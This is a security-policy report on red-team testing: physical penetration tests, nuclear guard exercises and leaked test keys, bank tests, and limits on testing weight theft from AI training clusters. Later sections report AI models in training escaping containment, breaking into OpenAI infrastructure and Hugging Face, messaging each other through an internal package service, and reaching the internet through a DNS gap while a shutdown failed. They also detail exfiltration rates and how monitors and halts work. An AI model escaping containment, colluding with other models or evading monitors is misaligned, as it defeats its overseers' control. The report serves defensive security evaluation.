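Some attacks are legal only if the right person has agreed to them. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its computer systems and buildings. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the $75,000 contract provided for a "physical penetration test", an attempt to get into the buildings. Just after midnight on 11 September, Coalfire testers Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn entered the Dallas County Courthouse and set off an alarm.

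In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the two testers say that six deputies and officers checked their authorisation and told them they were free to go, but that the sheriff then arrived and had them jailed. The sheriff insisted that only he could authorise such work at the courthouse, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). He also filed a burglary complaint against them, and their bail was $100,000, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020).

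The charges were later reduced to trespass, and the county attorney dropped them in January 2020 (Coalfire, *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests*, 2020). The testers remained in dispute with the county until January 2026, when they announced a settlement, which Reason puts at $600,000.

DeMercurio and Wynn had a letter of authorisation from the state, but county officials called it invalid because the county owned the courthouse and provided its security, according to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*. Investigators hired by the state courts thought the courts could probably manage security in courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but found it unclear whether the courts' authority went any further (Associated Press, 2019). The same letter caused no trouble at the state's own Judicial Branch Building, where a trooper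 checked the testers' authorisation and let them carry on.

The two sides also disagreed about what the state had ordered. The courts said they "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry, in a statement quoted in SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. The testers say the courts specifically asked for covert entry after hours. The investigators found the contract ambiguous, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it. The testers see the settlement as vindication, but it is not a court ruling on who could have authorised the entry.

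Written authority for a physical test therefore has to state which buildings, and which areas inside them, testers may enter, at what hours, and whether they may pick locks or force doors. Everyone who owns or guards those areas should sign it. For an AI developer that rents space in a data centre, that could mean the landlord, a security contractor and perhaps another tenant. The document also needs the telephone number of someone with authority who will answer at night. The Iowa investigators criticised the organisers for overlooking the risks of not telling local police. Telling one senior officer beforehand would reduce those risks without alerting every patrol.

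The arrests also made later tests less realistic. In October 2019, Iowa's chief justice banned physical break-ins and after-hours entry during courthouse tests. The same order required legal review of every contract and input from building security staff and sheriffs, which would have dealt with most of the original problem. The ban on after-hours entry went further and stopped testers from using the route that had just worked in Dallas County.

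### Nevo's proposal for tests by intelligence agencies

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues that commercial testers can't reproduce the most advanced techniques of state-sponsored attackers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The agencies would use zero-days, physical intrusion, social engineering and employee credentials, and companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

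The proposal would help most where red teams lack skill or money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the price of a single zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so few companies will pay for a red team to use several. Agencies that already have zero-days could use them to test how a cluster copes with an attack nobody has seen before. The agencies would also be more independent than a red team that the company chose and paid, which matters given the dispute over letting nuclear plants run their own exercises.

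But the agencies would have reason to hold back their best tools. A zero-day used in a test may show up in the company's logs, and once the vendor fixes the flaw, the agency can't use it against a foreign target. The tests might therefore resemble a capable state's routine operations rather than the top-priority operation that SL5 is meant to withstand. Three months is also short compared with the years RAND allows for such an operation, although agency testers could build on what they learned in the previous quarter.

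Consent would remain a problem. The proposal does not specify what legal authority the agencies would use or whether a company could refuse. A government might persuade a large cloud provider to take part more easily than a start-up could, but it would still need the provider's permission or a law that made permission unnecessary. The CIA's involvement would need particular care, because US law gives it no police powers or security role at home.

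Live-fire exercises would do little to lower the barriers to testing bribery, blackmail and threats. Threatening a researcher's family to test a company's security would be indefensible, whatever legal powers an agency had. The exercises would mainly make tests of the 22 routes already open to testers much more demanding, and might also allow tests of some of the supplier routes.

Another part of Nevo's plan could help more with bribery and coercion. Intelligence agencies would share information about threats to AI systems, and security clearances would be sped up so that key people in the industry could see it. Agencies know about recruitment attempts that never reached a court or a newspaper. Knowing about those cases could help a company better guess the chance of recruitment, which no exercise can measure.

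## Keeping defenders from preparing for the test instead of the attack

Defenders who know the date of a mock attack can put their best people on duty that week. If the scenario leaks, they also know where the attackers will break in. Even defenders who know neither may have faced similar tests so often that they have trained for those and neglected everything else. Each problem needs its own remedy, because keeping the date secret does not help if the red team uses the same tools every year.

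Preparing for a test can make a site safer, as when a plant builds a fence because inspectors are coming and then keeps it. Anyone reading the test result needs to know whether the preparation lasted and whether it would help against an attack the testers didn't choose.

### A year's notice and extra guards

According to GAO's 2003 review, the NRC used to give plants up to 12 months' notice of an inspection so that they could assemble a second team of guards. Many plants also used the time to add guards, fences and defensive positions, or to give their guards extra training, and they didn't have to tell the NRC about these changes.

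GAO's 80 inspection reports covered 68 sites between 1991 and 2001. An inspection usually included several mock attacks, and GAO counted the inspection as a failure if the attackers won at least one. At least 45 inspections tested strengthened defences, and 10 of those (22 percent) were failures. Of the 35 inspections where plants apparently used only the defences in their security plans, 19 (54 percent) were failures.

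Plants that strengthened their defenses failed less than half as often as those that didn't, but because plants chose whether to strengthen, the gap may not accurately measure the effect. It exaggerates the effect if the plants that chose to strengthen already had better guards, and understates it if the plants that added guards were the ones that expected to lose.

A more serious problem is that the reports left out much of what plants did to strengthen their defenses. Only 11 reports mentioned extra guards, but an NRC official told GAO that plants had used more guards than their security plans called for in 52 of the first 55 inspections, 80 percent more on average. At least seven of the 35 supposedly ordinary inspections must therefore have involved strengthened defenses.

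The number may be higher. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed. If the official was right, at most five of those 57 lacked extra guards, so at least 22 of the failures were at plants that had them. GAO's reports put only 10 failures in the strengthened group. If both counts use the same definition of failure, at least 12 failures are in the wrong group.

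| Assumption | Failures with strengthened defences | Failures with ordinary defences |
|---|---|---|
| GAO's grouping is right | 10 of 45 (22%) | 19 of 35 (54%) |
| Seven inspections are in the wrong group, none of them failures | 10 of 52 (19%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Seven are in the wrong group, all of them failures | 17 of 52 (33%) | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Twelve are in the wrong group, all of them failures | 22 of 57 (39%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |

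In the last row, the plants with strengthened defences do worse. If some successful inspections were also in the wrong group, the gap would open up again, so we can't tell from these figures how much the strengthening helped. It very likely helped at least a little, since in Lanchester's model 80 percent more guards make a force about three times as strong. It is safer to conclude that nearly all the early inspections tested a much larger guard force than would have met a real attack.

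Plants could send the extra guards home afterwards, because the NRC could enforce only what was in the security plan. In November 2000 the NRC banned plants from adding guards, barriers or defensive positions for an inspection. Only eight more inspections took place before the programme stopped in September 2001, too few to show whether the ban made a difference.

The Department of Energy gave its own sites up to a year's notice and let them upgrade, but it made them write the upgrades into their security plans and sent inspectors back to check. This is probably the better rule, because it leaves the site with stronger defences. It works well for lasting upgrades such as a fence, but less well for training, whose effects fade, or for having staff cancel their holidays.

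### Guards who had already watched the attack

On 26 June 2003, guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, fought off four mock attacks. Each live test cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the plant simulated most attacks on a computer and used live tests to check some of the results. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four. When the guards won all four, the site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation.

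The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two of the participating guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions or the directions they gave to others. But investigators who watched the simulations found that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. Investigators also heard that, after the first attack, word spread among the lower-ranking guards about the order of the remaining targets.

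The inspector general concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable. Four wins might have shown that the computer model was too pessimistic, which is something live tests are meant to reveal. But because of the leak, nobody could tell whether the model was wrong or the guards had known what was coming.

The investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had been leaking details of tests since the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the attackers would choose and whether they would stage a diversion. Witnesses also described guards following the mock attackers on their tour of the site, parking trucks where they would provide cover, and replacing less prepared colleagues with better prepared ones. Others said that guards had disabled their laser gear by taking out the batteries or putting them in backwards, or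 by covering the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

None of the witnesses had documents to support this. Two employees of Wackenhut, the security contractor, denied leaking anything. They said the company trained its guards on the site's most vulnerable areas, which the tests also focused on, so a colleague could easily have misunderstood. The inspector general still found the allegations credible and compelling.

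The contractor's explanation is plausible in general, because a well-run guard force should rehearse defending its weakest building. The timing of the training may help distinguish ordinary preparation from a leak. Guards who have practised at one building all year are probably well trained, but if they suddenly switch to one wall three weeks before a test, the change needs an explanation.

Wackenhut acknowledged that it had kept additional armed guards on standby for past tests. It had since begun taking a "snapshot" of where everyone was at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions. New laser gear could also record enough data to reveal some kinds of tampering, though not necessarily mud on a sensor. Nobody had used the data to reconstruct either of the two tests the investigators reviewed.

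### An answer key in a patrol car

Nine years later, federal inspectors returned to Y-12 after intruders had reached its uranium storage building. They planned to give the guards a written test and practical exercises. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August 2012, the night before the written test, an inspector found a copy of it, with answers, in a patrol car.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how the test leaked. The inspectors had sent it by encrypted email to trusted agents, people at the site who help plan a test and must keep it secret. An official at the company running Y-12 forwarded it for comment to a manager at the guard company who wasn't a trusted agent. The manager sent it on to two officers. By the next day, one of the officers was describing it to supervisors as revised "job knowledge questions" and emailing it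 to shift captains as a study aid.

The local news site Oak Ridge Today reported that the document was headed "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". Supervisors said they hadn't noticed the heading, but the inspector general did not believe them. The officer's email to the captains had warned against letting a guard have the questions "in hand during an audit". But the inspector general had no direct evidence that anyone intended to cheat. The inspectors rewrote the test before using it, and the guard company later lost its contract at Y-12.

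The inspectors had shared the test because they needed someone to check that the questions suited the site. The federal security official there said this wasn't his role, and inspectors said federal officials at many sites lacked the detailed knowledge to do it. The check was therefore left to the contractor whose guards were about to take the test. Afterwards, the inspectors started using emails that recipients couldn't forward, and at least once they checked a test in person.

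The U.S. Department of Energy's *EA-20 Appraisal Guide* (2026) tells assessors who can't find a suitable existing test to develop one with the organisation they are assessing, which could then coach its guards on the questions. Assessors could reduce this risk by writing 200 questions with the site and then privately choosing 30. Guards could still memorise all 200 answers, but they would learn most of the job by doing so.

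### Who has to know, and how to limit the damage

A nuclear exercise can't be a complete surprise, because someone has to schedule the armed guards who stay out of the mock battle. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Protective Force Assessment Guide* (2016) calls these guards the shadow force. At a power plant, the staff who write the controller matrix also know the whole attack beforehand.

The Department of Energy relies mainly on trusted agents to keep defenders from preparing for the test. Its 2016 guide describes a trusted agent as neutral, but the agent also works for the site or the federal office that oversees it. After the 2003 test, the inspector general questioned whether one contractor should both plan a test and fight in it, and recommended stronger barriers between the two jobs.

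Another protection is to tell fewer people the date. The U.S. Department of Energy now runs limited-notice tests, which usually take two or three days. It shares the yearly schedule only with its own assessment staff and typically gives the dates only to trusted agents, whom it identifies about 60 days ahead. A description of the tests follows about 30 days ahead. A dishonest trusted agent would still have weeks to leak the plan, but an ordinary guard shouldn't know that a test is coming. Assessors also evaluate how well a site manages its trusted agents, according to slides published by EFCOG, an association of the department's contractors.

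A catalogue of approved scenarios can limit the damage from a leak, depending on who chooses from it. According to the NRC, the Department of Energy's assessment teams pick from a catalogue prepared for each site. In EFCOG's slides, the site chooses or develops the scenario and justifies its choice to the assessors. If the guards have rehearsed four of a catalogue's 20 scenarios, an outsider picking at random has a 20 percent chance of choosing one of those four, whereas the site could choose one every time.

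Planners could also prepare three scenarios and draw one at random on the morning of the exercise. Even if all three leaked, the guards would still have to prepare for three attacks. Planners would have to write two extra scenarios, though they could save them for later exercises.

The ECB wants a bank's defenders to know nothing about a TIBER-EU test, but the bank's control team may know about it seven or eight months before the mock attack starts, which is not much less notice than nuclear plants used to get. Preparation can take six months from the official notification, and gathering intelligence and planning the attack then takes about six to nine weeks.

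A test is easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it. The ECB wants the control team to be as small as possible, and choosing experts who each know about several systems helps. Members may have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Everyone involved also has to use a code name for the firm. The code name is mainly meant to stop outsiders from learning which firm has the weaknesses, but it also means a stray email will reveal less to the firm's own staff.

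The control team's workload may still reveal the test. The ECB expects the team's leader to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on the test during the attack, and the other members 8 to 16 hours each. It acknowledges that members may struggle to do their normal jobs without raising suspicion. A dull cover story, such as a review of suppliers' contracts, would probably help.

Test managers can reject a test whose secrecy has failed, which gives firms a good reason to prevent leaks but also a reason to hide them. Test managers would learn about more leaks if they were more lenient when a firm promptly reported a leak than when they discovered it themselves.

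Nuclear regulators can't hide a mock gunfight from the armed guards beside it, so they try to control what a plant changes beforehand and who sees the plan. In banking, the ECB can hide a test intrusion into a firm's network from its defenders, but it relies on a few of the firm's own employees to keep the secret. An AI developer could combine the ECB's secrecy with the Department of Energy's requirement that any improvements made for a test be permanent.

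### Learning the test

Defenders can prepare for a predictable test even if nobody leaks its details. Between 1991 and 2001, the NRC's mock attackers never used some of the capabilities in the design basis threat. The official in charge told GAO that using them would have made the exercises too rigorous, and that the resulting losses might have ended the programme. A plant that noticed the pattern could have neglected its defences against those capabilities without affecting its results. By contrast, the Department of Energy tested the full threat and often went beyond it.

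Since then, the failure rate at nuclear plants has fallen from 47 percent to about 5 to 10 percent a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Although the group is a persistent critic of the NRC, it attributes the fall to better security, which probably explains much of it. But plants have also had seven rounds of exercises to learn what inspectors look for. That concern will grow when plants start designing the exercises themselves.

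Comparing guards' results against familiar and unfamiliar attacks is one way to separate the two explanations. If guards won 95 percent of exercises against familiar attacks and 70 percent against equally difficult new ones, much of their apparent skill would be specific to the test. At about 30 exercises a year, even a gap that large might take several years to show up clearly.

The ECB tries to keep its tests from becoming predictable. It tells testers to combine the techniques of different attackers instead of copying past scenarios. Each test has at least three scenarios, and one can be a "scenario-X", which may use methods no known attacker has tried. The ECB also strongly encourages firms to hire outside testers, partly because a firm's own testers already know what its alarms can detect. A firm that has used its own testers twice in a row must hire outside testers for the next test.

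Even outside testers become predictable if a firm hires them every time. After each TIBER-EU test, the testers and defenders go through the attack together. This review is one of the most useful parts of the exercise, but because of it, repeating the same attack three years later would mostly test what the defenders remember.

### Signs of preparation at an AI developer

The site manager at Y-12 became suspicious because there was a prediction to compare with the result. An AI developer can get a similar prediction by asking the red team to write down, before the attack starts, how likely the defenders are to notice each step. If the defenders do much better than predicted, the assessor should find out why. The defences may be better than the red team thought, but it's worth checking who had access to the test plan.

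Defenders can write an alarm that is triggered by a particular program's file fingerprint or by the address of the testers' server. Such an alarm will catch the same red team next year but may miss a thief who does the same things with different software. An assessor can look at when the security staff added each alarm that caught the testers and what triggers it. The best check is to have the red team repeat some steps with rewritten tools. If the defenders noticed nine of ten steps the first time and only three with the new tools, most of their success came from recognising the testers' tools.

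Staff may work out when a test is happening. The company might always test in the autumn or just before it releases a model, or employees might notice an invoice from a security firm or three senior engineers repeatedly attending the same meeting. To check for this, assessors can compare how quickly staff deal with ordinary alarms, unrelated to the red team, before, during and after the test. If the typical time is 40 minutes beforehand, 10 minutes during the test and 40 minutes again a month later, the staff probably knew about the test. If it stays at 10 minutes afterwards, the company may simply have improved. Rotas, cancelled holidays and a sudden rush to remove old accounts can provide further evidence.

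Assessors should ask the defenders, anonymously and before the debriefing, when they first suspected a test. Choosing the start date at random from an 18-month period would make the test window harder to guess. Staff would struggle to stay on special alert that long, and if they did, the company would be safer for most of that time.

If the flag in every exercise is a file on the same storage server, the company has an incentive to surround that server with alarms and neglect other places that hold the same weights, such as the machines that run the model for customers. If the flag is a decoy, defenders can also tune their alarms to it. An assessor can list every location that holds a full copy of the weights and compare how many alarms cover each one, how many people can log in and how often someone reviews the access records.

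Late in the test, the red team can try to reach a copy of the model weights that no previous test has targeted, if the control team lead and the outside overseer have privately agreed to this. If the defenders catch the red team within a day at the usual server but take two weeks to notice it at the new one, the company should use two weeks as its estimate of how long a thief would have.

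## What would be off limits on a live training cluster, and what each limit hides

A training run keeps making new copies of a model's weights, and some are much easier to steal than others. A rule that keeps testers away from one copy may therefore hardly matter, or it may stop them from trying the theft a real attacker would try first.

### Where the weights are during training

The working copy is in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, far more than one chip can hold. Engineers therefore split the model across many chips, and the fragment on each chip changes every few seconds. A thief would have to collect matching fragments from many machines and fit them together, or get the training program to do it.

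The training program already does something similar at regular intervals, when it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the whole model from which the run can restart after a fault. A checkpoint can reach about 14 terabytes because it also contains bookkeeping figures for each weight, but a thief needs only the 2 terabytes of weights. Clusters usually keep several checkpoints, and one from a week before the end of training is probably worth nearly as much as the finished model.

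Other copies are further from the training job. Researchers load checkpoints onto separate machines to evaluate them, and the finished model goes to the servers that handle customer requests, perhaps in several data centres. Operators also keep backups so that a fire or a mistaken command doesn't destroy months of work. Few people look at these backups, so nobody may notice that a former team member can still open them.

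All these other copies start out as ordinary files. They are complete, they don't change, and a thief can copy them with standard tools, so most thieves would prefer them to the chips' memory.

### What an interruption costs

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, and a fault in one machine can stop them all. The operator then pays for the idle chips and for repeating the work done since the last checkpoint:

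cost = number of chips × price per chip-hour × (hours halted + hours of work lost)

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, and it saves a checkpoint every hour. A fault at a random moment erases half an hour of work on average. If a tester's mistake causes a fault and halts the run for an hour, the average loss is 1.5 hours of cluster time, which costs 100,000 × $2 × 1.5, or $300,000.

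That would be a large loss from a typing error, but the same cluster costs $4.8 million a day to run. Developers have also accepted much longer interruptions for security. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while engineers strengthened and attacked the company's own research systems, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" from its new security standards but gives no figure. At the assumed price, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost $67 million, though a developer would presumably find other work for many of the chips.

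Undetected damage could cost far more than a halt. If a tester accidentally altered a checkpoint and nobody noticed for a week, repeating that week's training would cost about $34 million. That cost gives operators a strong reason to stop testers from changing checkpoints, but a much weaker reason to stop them from testing whether they could read them.

### The running job and the systems around it

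The most likely limit is a ban on touching the running job. Testers then can't find out whether an attacker could read the weights from the chips' memory, or change the training program to save an extra checkpoint somewhere less secure. If either attack would work, the defences will look better than they are.

A milder rule would let testers attack a small job that runs on the same cluster as the main training run, with the same software and permissions. If they crash it, the operator loses the use of a few dozen machines for an hour. The small job won't reproduce every problem of a run on 100,000 chips, but it should show whether one user can read another's memory or alter another's code.

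Operators would probably also exclude the management software, the firmware (the low-level software built into chips, network cards and servers) and the network fabric (the switches and cables that connect the machines). OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that its research systems run on Microsoft's Azure cloud and use Kubernetes, management software that decides which machines run which jobs and enforces rules on what each user may do. An attacker who took over Kubernetes could start a job with access to the checkpoints, or give an ordinary account administrator powers.

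An accident in July 2026 showed how much depends on these supporting systems. OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test evaded the controls meant to keep them offline. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). They reached the internet through Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. They also used Artifactory to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to be working separately.

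The models weren't trying to obtain weights, and they had no rules of engagement listing systems to avoid. A human red team might well have been ordered to leave Artifactory alone because so much other work relied on it. The operators would have been right to worry, because the service became unstable and stopped on 4 July. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of unexpected coordination between the models, unknown flaws in supporting software and indirect network paths. A test that excluded supporting systems could have missed two of those three factors.

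Testers can do a lot in these systems without endangering the run. They could log in to the management software with a researcher's permissions, read whatever those permissions allow and start small jobs of their own. If they found they could change or stop someone else's job, they would show an engineer that they could run the command, without running it. For firmware, the operator could take a few spare machines out of service, let the testers attack them, and reinstall everything before putting them back. The network fabric is harder to test safely, because one bad setting on a switch can affect the whole run. Testers could examine its settings, then wait until planned maintenance to make any changes or try them on a replica.

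### Copying 2 terabytes out

Organisers will probably forbid testers from copying real weights out of the company, and they should. But if they forbid all large transfers, the exercise won't test the limits and alarms on outgoing traffic, which may be a developer's last chance to stop a thief who has already reached the weights.

The direction of the error depends on what counts as a win for the testers. If they win as soon as they can open the weight file, the defences can look worse than they are, because the limits on outgoing data might still have stopped the theft. If they win only when the file is outside, and the rules forbid them to send it, the exercise will count the defences as successful however weak they are.

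Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights of its Claude models. Because the weights file is large, the limits are meant to force a thief either to copy it slowly over a long time or to send enough traffic to attract attention. In May 2025 Anthropic called these limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before someone noticed. It gave no rate, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. The limits may also have changed a good deal in the year and a half since.

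At 1 megabyte a second, copying two terabytes takes about 23 days. At a tenth of that rate, it takes about 231 days. A thief can shrink the file by rounding each weight from two bytes to half a byte, which usually makes the model somewhat worse but leaves it usable.

| Size of the file | Copying rate | Time for the whole file | Share copied in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | All of it |
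| 2 terabytes | 0.1 megabytes a second | 231 days | 12% |
| 0.5 terabytes | 1 megabyte a second | 6 days | All of it |
| 0.5 terabytes | 0.1 megabytes a second | 58 days | 48% |

If the red team reaches the file with four weeks left and copies at 0.1 megabytes a second, it gets 12 percent of the full-size file out before the test ends. Twelve percent of a model is almost useless to a thief, so the company might report that nobody stole the weights. But if nobody noticed the copying, a real thief would have kept going.

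The short test can also be unfair to the defenders. If they have a 1 percent chance each day of noticing the slow copying, they have about a 25 percent chance of catching it within four weeks, but about a 90 percent chance over the full 231 days. An evaluator who wrote "undetected" beside the four-week result would underrate a fairly good defence.

Testers might be tempted to copy faster to finish. To get 2 terabytes out in four weeks, they would need to copy about 0.83 megabytes a second, eight times the patient thief's rate. That might set off an alarm the thief would never have triggered, and the company would get credit for a detection that depended on the testers' haste.

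A better rule is to copy worthless data, such as a decoy weight file, at a realistic rate to a server the control team has approved. The copying can begin on the first day from a separate foothold, while other testers are still trying to reach the real storage. After a 12-week test, the slow copy would be 36 percent complete, and defenders with the same 1 percent chance of noticing it each day would have had about a 57 percent chance of catching it. The test report should give the copying rate, the number of days it ran and the time of any alarm.

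A training cluster has little reason to send much data outside, so its limit on outgoing data can be very low. Servers that answer customers have to send text all day, and if that text totals 1 terabyte a day, their limit has to be above roughly 12 megabytes a second. A thief who disguised stolen data as a tenth of that traffic could remove a 2-terabyte file in about 20 days. Testers should therefore try these servers' outgoing connections too, and look for machines exempt from the limit. Anthropic lists reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its remaining tasks, which suggests that it had some in 2025.

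### Suppliers, researchers and the calendar

An exercise that excludes the cloud provider and hardware makers doesn't test the risk from anyone at those firms who can touch the machines. Getting the firms' consent to an attack is difficult, but some of the risk can be tested without one. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, parts fail constantly, and technicians take away drives that may have held checkpoints. The control team could give the red team a drive that a technician has just removed and see whether the testers can read it. If the provider agrees, a tester could also work as a technician, with an ordinary badge, on machines that no other customer uses.

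These measures would still not test defenses against a dishonest engineer at the cloud provider or a hidden flaw in a chip. Anthropic requires outside firms that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and tests by simulated attackers. This requirement is worth having in a contract, but it doesn't show whether the controls work.

Operators may ask testers to leave researchers alone because they are busy, or because deceiving them would cause resentment. The test then leaves out everything that depends on how researchers behave. In Anthropic's system for approving access to weights, for example, an employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Even if the technical part works, the second person may approve every request without reading it, and a test that excludes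 researchers would miss this.

Testers could measure this without phishing anyone. They could use an account with a researcher's permissions to submit ten plausible but unnecessary requests over several weeks, and count how many the approvers question. The control team would block access after each approval. If approvers grant nine of the ten without question, the second person would do little to stop a thief with one stolen account and key.

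How to interpret a test that leaves researchers alone also depends on what the defences are meant to stop. Anthropic's May 2025 standard was meant to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process weights. It was not meant to stop employees who had such access or could request it, or states that target the company specifically. A test that left those employees alone might match the standard reasonably well, but it would be no evidence that the weights were safe from a recruited researcher.

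Fixed windows are easy to justify because engineers can stand by and the run may already be paused for maintenance. But the attack then comes when the right people are awake and the system is in a known state. Like advance notice, this usually makes the defences look better, though it can also lead defenders to dismiss a real alarm.

A single test window will also miss temporary mistakes. OpenAI warns that working systems change quickly and that several apparently unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap. Suppose one such gap stays open for three days in a 91-day quarter. Testers who may attack only in one fixed week have about an 11 percent chance of testing while it is open. Spreading the same seven days across the quarter raises the chance to about 31 percent. One day is too short for people to work through a complicated attack, but long enough for automated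 tools to repeat a long list of checks. OpenAI recommends that organisations have AI agents continuously try to break their main protections.

### Whether the defenders can stop the job

If halting a run costs $300,000, the organisers may tell the defenders to announce a halt instead of ordering one. A controller writes down the time, and everyone agrees that the attack would have ended then. The exercise therefore doesn't test whether the job would have stopped.

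On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. An exercise in which staff only announce a halt, without carrying it out, would have recorded a very good response, complete within 20 minutes, and missed the failed shutdown.

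How much such a delay would help a thief depends on the limits on outgoing data. At 1 megabyte a second, the thief would get 9 gigabytes in two and a half hours, less than half a percent of the 2-terabyte file. At 1 gigabyte a second, the thief would have the whole file in 33 minutes. A company that tests only its limits or only its ability to halt could easily misjudge how well protected it is.

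OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research job in which a model produces output, stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself fails. 日本時事新聞 adds that the system works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, and that OpenAI is trying to remove the 35-second delay.

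This should help a great deal with a model that misbehaves, but it might do nothing to stop a thief with a stolen storage password, who can copy a checkpoint without running any model. A test of weight protection has to include the steps that would stop that thief, such as closing the account and cutting the network connection.

The decision to halt needs testing as well. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its teams should pause any activity that triggers a top-priority alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule is clear, and an evaluator can time people against it. But if defenders only have to announce a halt, without stopping anything, they may call one sooner than they would if it cost $300,000 and angered a research director.

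The milder rule is to allow one real halt. The control team would set aside money for it beforehand, and the engineers would confirm that a recent checkpoint works. The defenders wouldn't know that anyone had approved the cost. For later alarms, they could halt a small job through the same system, which would test the system again but not whether the defenders would be willing to stop an expensive run.

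### Which limits distort the result most

| Limit | Defence left untested | How the result changes | Milder rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with the running job | Protection of chip memory and training code | Defences look slightly better | Attack a small job on the same cluster |
| No attacks on management software, firmware or network fabric | Limits on administrators' powers, separation between jobs | Defences look much better | Read without changing; use spare machines for firmware |
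| No copying out | Outgoing limits and traffic alarms | Either direction, depending on the flag | Copy worthless data at a thief's rate |
| No attacks on suppliers | Suppliers' staff and equipment | Defences look better by an unknown amount | Try to read removed drives; play a technician |
| No targeting of researchers | Second-person approval, resistance to deception | Defences look better | Send requests to the real approvers |
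| Fixed windows | Response at other times, temporary gaps | Defences usually look better | Spread short tests over random days |
| No halting | The halt system and the decision to use it | Either direction, depending on how evaluators score an announced halt | Pay for one real halt |

Operators are likely to care most about the ban on touching the running job, which probably distorts the result less than the other limits do. The same weights are in checkpoints and backups, where they are easier to steal, so a thief would seldom need the copy in memory. But if a developer encrypts its stored copies well and gives almost nobody the key, the chips' memory may become the easiest place to steal the weights from, because the chips need the weights in a form they can use.

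Excluding management software is a much stronger candidate for the worst limit. Whoever controls that software may be able to reach every stored copy of the weights at once, and people with ordinary accounts have to use it every day. A test that avoids the software will miss any serious flaw in it, however long the test runs.

A ban on copying the weights out of the cluster is about as bad, for a different reason. There are many ways to reach the file, but nearly all remote thefts of weights end with a large transfer. If limits on outgoing data would stop six of every ten thieves who reach the file, a test that ends there would record ten successes where real thieves would have had four. If the limits would stop none, the test wouldn't reveal it, and the company may go on relying on a defence that doesn't work.

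The ban on halting ranks next and matters most where limits on outgoing data are weak. September's failure suggests that developers shouldn't assume a stop button works. Excluding researchers may distort the result just as much at a company that gives many of them access to the weights, though copied permissions and test requests recover much of the lost evidence. Excluding suppliers is harder to rank because almost nobody outside those firms knows how easily a thief could get in through them. The milder rules cover only a small part of that problem.

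A developer with a small test budget should therefore drop the running job from the test first and spend the money on the management software, a realistic transfer and one real halt.

### What developers disclose about their own tests

OpenAI has published the most detail about attacks on its own training systems. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how OpenAI contains models during research. The company trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of separation, as 日本時事新聞 reports. The layers are a restricted space for each task, a virtual machine that separates the task from the underlying computer, and a barrier around the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these layers or reach the internet. If the monitors detect that a model in training has got online, they alert the security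 staff and stop the job automatically.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, reports that the company's red-teaming agents found real weaknesses, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. These findings are better evidence of a serious test than a clean result would have been. The attacks also targeted the layers between a job and the outside world, which a cautious operator would be most inclined to put off limits.

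Continual testing doesn't find everything in time. OpenAI was already investing in automated attacks on its boundaries in August, but a model in training found the DNS gap in September. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

These tests differ somewhat from a test of weight protection because the attacker is a model that starts inside a job and tries to get out. A thief who had taken over a job would meet many of the same barriers, so the results are useful evidence about that route. But a thief might instead steal a researcher's login, bribe a technician or copy an old backup. The thief would then have to get terabytes out unnoticed, while a model can break containment with a single short message.

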